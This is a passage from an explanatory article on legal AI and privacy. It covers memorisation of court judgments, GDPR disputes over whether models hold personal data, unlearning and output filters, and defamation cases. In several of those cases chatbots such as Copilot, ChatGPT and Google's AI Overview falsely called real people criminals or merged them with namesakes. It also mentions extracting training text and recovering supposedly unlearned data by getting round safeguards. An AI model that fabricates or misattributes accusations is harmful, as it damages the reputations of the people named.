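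These findings cover all the inserted texts together, so they don't give a rate for litigants. Applicants to an international court are not typical litigants either.

*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) used 15,496 sentences from judgments, in which 60 per cent of the distinct words appeared in only one sentence. The researchers treated these words as indirect identifiers and avoided training the model to reproduce them. They report a better balance between privacy and usefulness than the other methods they tried. This is promising, but a rare word doesn't always identify someone, and the model was a version of BERT, which fills in missing words rather than writing answers like a chatbot.

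*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) proposes testing for memorised precedents by replacing the case names in a legal question with invented ones, to see whether a model was relying on the names. This test could show that a model recognises a famous case, but not what the model would reveal about the parties.

### One judgment or hundreds of copies

A tenant who lost a dispute over a deposit may appear in only one judgment on one website, which might not allow crawlers, but a defendant in a notorious murder trial appears in the judgment, the appeal, several legal databases and thousands of news reports. Developers often remove duplicate texts before training. This helps when the copies are identical, but does little about news reports, because each newspaper describes the verdict in its own words.

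The number of copies also varies by country. As *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* points out, nobody can hold copyright in US federal court opinions, and several websites carry them. An ordinary American litigant may therefore appear in training data several times, even without press coverage.

Fine-tuning can make an obscure person much more prominent in a model's training data. If Fennick Legal fine-tuned an existing model on its 200,000 criminal judgments, and they averaged 5,000 tokens each, the data would total a billion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Toller's judgment would make up a 15,000 times larger share of Fennick's data than of a general collection the size of Llama 3's, and developers often train on fine-tuning data more than once. Wei and colleagues advise developers to dilute sensitive text in a large collection and place it early in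 training. Fennick would concentrate it in a small collection and add it late, although Wei and colleagues' experiments did not cover fine-tuning, where memorisation can work differently.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested fine-tuning on artificial financial documents and real German hospital records. With the artificial documents, fine-tuning made every type of personal information easier to extract. With the hospital records, models sometimes revealed fewer dates and postal codes than before fine-tuning, but the risk to names persisted. Judgments are probably closer to hospital records than to artificial financial documents, so names should be the first concern for developers of legal AI. The surest protection is to mask names before training.

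### Does a model contain personal data?

Regulators and lawyers disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data. If it does, storing or sharing the model counts as processing that data, and Toller can ask for changes to the model itself. Otherwise, his rights cover only what people type into the system and the answers it gives.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) takes the narrower view. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) explains that a model splits "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and keeps only relationships between such fragments. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers as personal data because each can point to a particular person, but according to the authority, a fragment like "ller" does not point to anyone.

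HmbBfDI accepts that researchers have extracted training text from models, but doubts that this proves the models store personal data in the legal sense. Extraction takes expertise, time and money, and may break German law. An attacker also needs the original training data to tell memorized text from fabricated text, and developers rarely publish all of it.

Nolte and colleagues give four replies. The GDPR covers information in any format, including a JPEG file that nobody can read without software. A statistical report contains no personal data, but people can't ask it about a named person as they can a model. Inaccurate information can still be personal data. Finally, they located and changed a fact about a person inside a model, which they take as proof that the model had stored it.

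If the Hamburg argument about fragments were right, a typed judgment would contain no personal data either, because its individual letters don't point to anyone. The argument about effort is better, but it is weak for judgments because anyone can check a chatbot's answer about Toller against the court's website without seeing the training data.

Nolte and colleagues also overstate their case. The fact they changed was the US president's surname, which does little to show that models store facts about obscure people. Their claim that GPT has probably memorised anyone whose information was on a website is hard to reconcile with the results of Luo and colleagues.

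*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes the middle position that a model contains personal data only for someone who is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that brings the data out. On this view, a model might contain personal data about Toller for a landlord who types in Toller's name, but it would contain none for a company that uses it to translate manuals. The later *EDPS v SRB* ruling, which judged coded data from the recipient's point of view, gives this approach some support. But the approach offers little help to a developer who puts a model online for everyone, because somebody will eventually type in the name.

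The EU's regulators reached a different conclusion from Hamburg's in December 2024. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the data:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain the data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident.

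Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model. They can be more lenient with a model that only a company's employees can access than with a public one. They look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether it used techniques that limit the influence of any one record, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Resisting those attacks doesn't show that the model would resist others. A developer without adequate records may fail the assessment even if its model reveals no personal data.

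This test is hard to pass because no experiment can show that every possible prompt is safe. Fennick might fail it because of what it is designed to do. The EDPB says that a model intended to answer questions about specific people from its training data cannot be anonymous, so an assistant that discusses leading criminal cases by the defendants' names would probably not count as anonymous.

Nolte and colleagues read the Opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. The EDPB doesn't go that far, and leaves authorities to decide case by case. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, has also moved away from Hamburg's reasoning. In July 2025 it opened a public consultation and stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data, both word for word and in substance (BfDI, 2025).

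### Using an unlawfully trained model

Suppose Fennick trained its model without a legal basis and then sold it to an insurance company. HmbBfDI would hold only Fennick responsible for the training, so the insurer could use the model as long as its own inputs and outputs complied with the law.

The EDPB's answer depends on what the model retains and who uses it:

- **If Fennick itself uses a model that retains personal data**, the authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes that use unlawful. The breach counts against Fennick if it relies on legitimate interest.
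- **If the insurer uses such a model**, it should first check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. Riskier uses call for more thorough checks. A supplier's declaration that its system complies with EU law does not settle the matter.
- **If Fennick makes the model anonymous first**, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not carry over. Fennick has to prove that the model is anonymous.

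The last rule lets a company profit from unlawful training once it has anonymised the model. This is defensible because an anonymous model no longer exposes anyone. Fennick would still face penalties for the training itself. An authority can fine a developer, order it to delete part or all of the dataset, or have the model deleted if that is proportionate. National law may add restrictions, as in Italy, which forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

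The Opinion concentrates on breaches of Articles 5 and 6. The rule Fennick is most likely to have broken is Article 10, which covers criminal-offence data, so the Opinion leaves open how far such a breach would affect the insurer.

### Two removal requests

Toller wants people to stop finding his quashed conviction. Tom Ardley, the witness in Halvick's case whose treatment for alcohol dependence the judge mentioned, wants his name removed. Suppose the court agrees to mask Ardley's name a year after publishing the judgment.

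The court has hidden Ardley's name on its website, as he wanted, but anyone who compares the new version with an old copy can see which name it hid. Toller will find erasure harder to get, because a court normally has to keep its original record and a legal duty to publish can override a request for erasure. A prominent link to the acquittal might help him more, because people who had already heard about the conviction would learn that an appeal court had quashed it.

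A legal database can replace Ardley's judgment within minutes of learning about the change, and add a warning to Toller's. Search engines can also handle large numbers of requests to remove links, because each request points to a web address. Staufer cites a 2019 study which found that Google received about 47,000 of these requests a month, 84 per cent of them from private individuals.

Fennick can delete Toller's judgment from its dataset just as easily, and would have to if it never had authority to process his conviction. The GDPR also requires it to notify everyone it gave the data to of the deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Fennick had put the dataset online for anyone to download, it might not know who the recipients were. The university that holds Ardley's judgment could try to rely on the research exception to erasure, but it would struggle to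 explain why its study needs a name that the court has masked.

If a company has already trained a model on the judgment, it first has to find out what the model retains about the person named in it. Nolte and colleagues suggest trying structured prompts under different settings, or inviting the person to propose prompts. They add that the company should warn the person that no search can find everything and that some of the model's answers may be invented.

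If the developer keeps training the model on other text, Ardley's name may fade, as early texts did in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. But later text that resembles the old judgment could bring the name back. Training on the masked version doesn't solve the problem, because it teaches the model another way to describe the witness without removing the first.

### Retraining, unlearning and filters

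| | Retraining without the data | Machine unlearning or editing | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very high for a large model, modest for a small fine-tuned one | Lower, but engineers must find the facts and test the result | Low |
| What it removes | Everything the model learned only from the deleted texts | Some facts, without a guarantee | Nothing from the model; it blocks answers |
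| Known failures | Other texts may contain the same facts, and old copies of the model survive | Rephrased questions or further training can bring the facts back | Reworded answers get through, and namesakes lose answers about themselves |

The electricity alone for training a large model can cost several million dollars, according to Nolte and colleagues, so no developer will retrain one for each deletion request. A developer could instead collect the requests and apply them to its next model. It could also split the training data into parts and train on each separately, so that a deletion affects only one part, but it has to plan this before training begins.

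Fennick is in a better position because it can go back to the general model it started from and repeat only the fine-tuning, without Toller's judgment. This would not remove anything the general model had already learned about Toller from newspapers. Small legal models may carry a higher risk of memorisation, but they are also the ones that developers can afford to retrain.

Machine unlearning tries to remove information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Engineers prepare one set of texts or facts for the model to forget and another for it to retain. Some methods train the model further to make it less likely to reproduce the first set while preserving its performance on the second. Others look for the parameters most involved in a fact and change only those.

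Nolte and colleagues used an editing method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to change the US president's surname from "Trump" to "Macron". The model then answered "Macron" to the original prompt, and its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. But when they asked about the president in different words, it still answered "Trump". A company that tested only the original prompt would have wrongly told the person concerned that the edit had worked.

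Staufer adds that people can often recover supposedly forgotten information by training a model further or getting round its safeguards, and that it is hard to confirm that a model has forgotten anything. Unlearning also requires a list of what to forget. To remove Toller's conviction, Fennick would have to gather the facts about him from every judgment and news report it used, and would end up with a more complete file on him than before. In their 2026 review of the research, Staufer and Morehouse still list scale, guarantees and resistance to relearning among the unsolved problems.

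A filter checks prompts or answers and blocks those that contain certain information. A company can add Toller's name in a day, so a filter is the best first response to an urgent request. But a filter on his name would also block answers about other people called Marek Toller, and might let through a description such as "the bus driver convicted of assaulting a passenger in 2015". The company also has to keep a list of the people whose information it blocks, which would be valuable to a thief. Anyone who downloads the model and runs it without the filter can still get the blocked answers.

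*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that extracting training text remained a risk in commercial systems, even though AI companies train models to refuse such requests. Filtering out one name is easier than blocking the long book passages tested in that paper, but even a single failure reveals the person's conviction.

### The limits of the right to erasure

Under Article 17 GDPR, Toller can require a company to erase his data only on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing or a successful objection. Even then, the company can refuse if it needs the data for free expression, a legal duty or a legal claim, among other reasons. A newspaper could probably keep an accurate report of his 2015 trial in its archive. If a model was trained on both that report and the judgment, deleting the judgment would not be enough to remove information about the trial from the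 model.

Article 17 contains no exception for deletion that is merely difficult, but the EDPB allows authorities to consider technical and financial feasibility when deciding what to order. An authority might accept a filter now if the company agrees to remove the data when it trains its next model. That seems a sensible compromise for a large general model. Fennick has less excuse for delay because it can repeat its fine-tuning without the data.

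On the Hamburg view, Toller's rights concern only inputs and outputs, so a reliable filter would fully satisfy them. Nolte and colleagues also suggest that some providers may be able to filter answers and leave the model unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their main argument, because if the model itself is personal data, a filter hides Toller's conviction without erasing it.

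## Asking an AI system about a person by name

Even if a model retained nothing about Nora Halvick from its training, it can still answer a question about her if it can search. The answer then depends on which documents it finds and whether it connects them to the right person.

### From a name to a profile

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot, "Has Nora Halvick been in court?" A system with search typically works like this:

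1. **It writes searches.** The model turns the question into queries such as "Nora Halvick judgment" and "N. Halvick tribunal".
2. **It finds matches.** A search engine returns documents that contain those words. Many systems also look for texts with a similar meaning, which works well for "back injury at work" and badly for a rare surname.
3. **It fetches passages.** Software cuts the documents into pieces and adds the highest-ranked pieces to the model's input. The rest of each judgment stays behind.
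4. **It joins them.** Somewhere in the process, the system treats the mentions of "Halvick" as one person or several. Data companies use special software for this, which compares birth dates and addresses. A chatbot may do it only implicitly, while writing.
5. **It writes a summary**, often with links.

An agent can search again using what it has read. If the first judgment names Halvick's employer, the agent can search for the employer and find a second case.

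A landlord who runs a keyword search for the name Halvick gets a list of documents. To learn anything from them, he has to open them, read at length and notice that one Halvick supervises a warehouse and another is a dentist. An AI system decides for him which cases concern the same person, and it seldom shows that it has done so. Within seconds, it combines cases that nobody had put together before into a paragraph about someone's character.

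### Twelve people called Adam Verrill

In an invented country, 12 adults are called Adam Verrill. Four of them appear in a total of ten published judgments. A landlord wants to know about one of the 12, an electrician who has applied for a flat.

| Adam Verrill | Judgments | What happened | What a careless summary could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, 61 | 3 | Suppliers accused him of forging invoices, and the judge rejected the accusation | "Forged invoices" |
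| Accountant, 45 | 2 | A court convicted him of fraud, and an appeal court acquitted him | "Convicted of fraud" |
| Surveyor, 52 | 4 | He gave expert evidence about damp | "Involved in four housing disputes" |
| Electrician, 34 | 1 | He sued a former landlord for his deposit and won | "In dispute with a previous landlord" |

A system that matches on the name alone would attach all ten judgments to the electrician, though nine concern somebody else. It would give the same profile to the eight Verrills who have never been in court. In general, if *n* people share a name and each judgment concerns one of them, matching a judgment on the name alone is right for one person and wrong for the other *n* − 1. If users ask about all of them equally often, (*n* − 1)/*n* of the matches are wrong, which is 92 per cent for 12 people.

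Good models do better than this when the passages mention ages and jobs. Adding a town to the question also helps. If three of the Verrills live in the electrician's town and the judgments mention it, the share of wrong matches falls to two in three. A date of birth would nearly always show whether a match is right, but courts often remove birth dates to protect privacy. A stranger can then use the full name in a judgment to accuse the electrician, who has little information in it to clear himself.

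The other mistakes in the table come from reading only part of the record. Judges usually set out what each side alleges before deciding who is right. If the search finds the paragraph where the suppliers describe forged invoices but misses the one 60 paragraphs later where the judge rejects this, the model gets only the accusation. The search may also miss the accountant's acquittal, which is in a separate document that may not use the word "fraud" at all. Links don't prevent these mistakes, since every statement in the false profile could link to a genuine judgment.

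Matching people by name alone caused harm long before chatbots existed. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, a credit bureau had compared only first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. A car dealer refused to sell to one customer because of the resulting alert. The bureau had put such alerts in the files of 8,185 people in the case and had sent the alerts for 1,853 of those people to businesses. The Court let only those 1,853 people claim damages for the false alerts, because nobody outside the bureau had seen the other people's alerts.

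### The court reporter and the Norwegian father

Martin Bernklau reported on trials in Tübingen, Germany, for decades. In 2024 he entered his name and town in Microsoft's Copilot to see how his articles were doing online. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot described him as a confessed child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler of widows. These descriptions were of defendants in trials he had reported on. Copilot also gave his address and telephone number.

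Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) describes an AI system that presented the reporter as a criminal because his byline was on many stories about crimes. It attributes the error to the statistical way language models work. Judges, prosecutors and forensic experts could be misidentified in the same way, because a criminal judge's name appears alongside far more crimes than any one offender's. Judgments state people's roles more clearly than newspaper bylines do, but the retrieved passage may not include a person's role.

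Prosecutors rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because they could find no real person who could be considered the author. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared. They came back three days later, according to a television report transcribed by the video platform alugha. Microsoft referred the reporters to its terms of use, which disclaimed liability for Copilot's answers, and Bernklau hired a lawyer. There seems to be no public report of how the dispute ended. When a journalist at The Decoder asked Copilot about him after the story broke, it relied on the news coverage and accurately described him as the man whom a chatbot had falsely called a child molester, which still linked his name to the crime.

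Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, had never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received 21 years in prison. noyb (2025), which filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority, points out that the answer also correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

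OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint with what noyb calls a template reply. noyb argues that the company broke the GDPR's accuracy principle, and that a warning about possible mistakes amounts to admitting the breach. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to impose a fine. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since become the lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026. Italy had fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations, one of the few large penalties against a chatbot developer in Europe. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports.

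noyb accepts that ChatGPT became less likely to repeat the Holmen story once it could search the web. Search gives a model something real to rely on, so it has less need to invent. But it also gives the model other people's crimes to confuse with the person in the question, which is closer to what happened to Bernklau. Better masking of judgments might reduce that kind of confusion, but it could have done nothing for Holmen, since no judgment about him existed.

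### Real convictions attached to the wrong person

Several lawsuits concern real criminal cases that an AI system attributed to the wrong person. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* covers a dispute in which Bing's AI-assisted search combined information about a businessman with information about a man from a group of US citizens who had tried to join the Taliban. The two men had the same surname, and their first names differed only in the order of two letters. A judge later sent the claim to private arbitration, so there was no public ruling on the error.

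Google's AI Overview, the summary that often appears above its search results, wrongly described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender, attributing to him the offences of a man who shared only his surname. MacIsaac told reporters that the claims came from articles about this other man in Atlantic Canada, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. He lost a concert because of the error, according to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). Google responded that it uses such mistakes to improve its systems. MacIsaac sued for 1.5 million Canadian dollars in February 2026 but later dropped the case, Turtle Island News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* reports.

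James Keene's case is harder to correct because part of the criminal record is his own. Keene, an author, went to prison for a drug offence and then helped the FBI by befriending a suspected serial killer, a story that became a television series. He alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview described him as serving life for murdering three women. The life sentence appears to belong to the suspected killer. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from a small site that follows AI lawsuits, reports that Keene complained to Google within days and that he says he received a private apology. He alleges that the life sentence reappeared in June 2026, and that in September another Overview added weapons to his drug conviction. He has not proved these allegations in court, but if they are true, complaining about one false statement did little to prevent others.

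AI systems can wrongly describe people who reported a crime as the ones who committed it. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, found that ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose.

### Who is responsible for the answer

The most detailed ruling so far came on 28 May from a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026). Two publishing companies had found that Google's AI Overview connected them with subscription scams. The Overview cited a lawyers' warning about other businesses. Google argued that readers could check the links themselves.

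The judges held Google directly responsible because the Overview was Google's own statement and contained a connection that appeared on none of the linked pages. They reasoned that people accept a complete answer without checking it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. They also worried that victims would be left without a remedy, since the companies could not sue the linked websites for a false statement those websites had never made. The court banned most of the disputed statements and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google planned to appeal, according to Security Management.

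The claimants were companies, but the court derived their protection from the right that protects people's reputations, so Adam Verrill could make much the same argument. It is less clear how a court would treat an Overview that stayed close to its sources. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) contrasts the ruling with one made in Berlin four days later, about an Overview on perfumes that largely repeated the ordinary search results. The Berlin court refused to treat the text as Google's own use of a trademark. Trademark use is a different legal question, but the contrast suggests that an operator bears more responsibility when its system does more to evaluate and combine what it finds.

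A business that puts someone else's chatbot on its website may be liable too. A German appeal court in Hamm held a company's managers responsible for its chatbot's false claims about two doctors' qualifications, but allowed a further appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) adds that California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A letting agency that uses a chatbot to screen applicants probably could not place all the blame on the developer.

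American courts have given disclaimers more weight. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT, asked to summarise a real lawsuit, falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. The journalist who asked had seen the warnings and did not believe the answer. Two later claims against Google have got past the first stage. One is the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over invented crimes, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), and the other is part of Keene's case. Keene counts as a limited public figure, so must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private litigant such as Halvick would usually need to prove only carelessness.

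The database that supplied an accurate judgment has the best defence, at least against a claim about errors the AI system added. The user's defence is weaker. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it doesn't cover someone who looks up a new neighbour out of curiosity, but it does cover a letting agency that looks up every applicant. If the agency then tells the landlord that Verrill is a fraudster, the agency is making the accusation itself.

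### De-listing and background checks

Suing over false statements would not help Tom Ardley, because the judge's account of his treatment for alcohol dependence is true. The Munich judges noted that people must normally put up with true statements of fact, even harmful ones. Ardley would have to rely on data protection law, including the right to have links removed from search results for his name.

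The Court of Justice recognised a person's right to have some pages removed from search results for their name in *Google Spain* in 2014. A newspaper had announced in 1998 that a man's property would be auctioned because of his debts, and it later put the announcement online. The newspaper could keep the page, but Google had to stop listing it under his name if his rights outweighed the public's interest. The Court reasoned that searching for a name gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that they could hardly have assembled otherwise. A chatbot's answer about a named person fits that description even better than a list of links does.

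In 2022 the Court added that people who complain of inaccuracy must supply evidence that the information is clearly wrong, though they don't need to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. Marek Toller could send the judgment acquitting him. The electrician would have to prove that he is a different Adam Verrill, perhaps by giving Google the birth date that the court left out.

De-listing is hard to apply to AI answers because it only removes a web address from the search results for a person's name. Google can still list the page when someone searches for "bus driver assault 2015". An AI agent could run that search, read the page and name Marek Toller in its answer. To respect the de-listing decision, the developer would have to keep the page out of any answer to a question about Toller, however the agent found it. A chatbot company that uses several search engines may not receive their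 lists of removed links.

De-listing decisions also depend on the individual. In 2018 the English High Court considered two businessmen with old convictions and ordered Google to de-list reports about the one who had shown remorse, but not about the other, who had misled the public and was still in business. A chatbot would need a record of such decisions to follow them, because it cannot work them out from the original judgments.

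Background-check law sets time limits that AI answers lack. In Britain, many convictions become "spent" after a set period. A basic official check then leaves them out, and most employers are not allowed to refuse someone a job because of them. A judgment published online can remain available after the conviction is spent. The time limits in the US Fair Credit Reporting Act might not apply to a general chatbot. EU law also restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. This restriction could therefore apply to a company that scores tenants from their court history, even if a landlord makes the final choice.

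### What products do with a private name

Legal research tools mostly treat a name as an ordinary search term, and some, such as Liga Zakon's, also trace a person across rulings. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis sell separate public-records services to investigators, who must state a permitted purpose before searching some of the data. That check relies on customers' honesty, but general chatbots usually have no such check.

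General chatbots follow broader rules. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, the models were supposed to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people even if it was somewhere online, but could give generally public information about public figures. Neither rule clearly covers a judgment about Ardley, because it is an official public document about a private man's illness. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also prohibited automating important decisions about housing or employment without human review. A landlord who reads the answer before rejecting Verrill is a human reviewer, so the policy wouldn't help Verrill much.

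In Wen and Li's tests, the effect of a privacy instruction varied with the model, so you can't tell from a policy's rules what a product will do. Blocking particular names is a cruder method. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood's. This prevented another false accusation against him but also stopped people from asking about his work as a mayor.

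### Reasons to allow the question

Bernklau and Holmen each found the AI systems' errors about them by entering their own names. They would not have discovered these errors if the systems had refused every question about a private person.

Journalists need name searches to find out whether a surgeon has lost several negligence cases or a judge has heard cases involving a friend. They can check the judgments and ask the person for a response before publishing. Researchers need to follow repeat litigants, though a code can often replace the name. Lawyers have to check for conflicts of interest before accepting a client, but they need only a list of cases in which the name appears, with the parties and their lawyers, and not personal details such as someone's drinking.

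Requests made for personal safety are the hardest to refuse. A woman about to move in with a man has a much stronger interest in his convictions for violence than a landlord has in Halvick's back injury. In England and Wales, she can ask the police whether he has a history of abuse, under a scheme known as Clare's Law. The police can see records that no court has published and can confirm that they have the right man, but she may have to wait for an answer. A chatbot is faster, but published judgments leave out many convictions, so "I found nothing" could falsely reassure her.

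A system could serve most of these users without writing a profile. It could ask which Adam Verrill the user means, list judgments separately unless a detail such as an age or address connects them, and give each person's role and the final outcome. A reporter or lawyer would need a few more minutes, but the system would no longer attribute a fraud conviction to the electrician.
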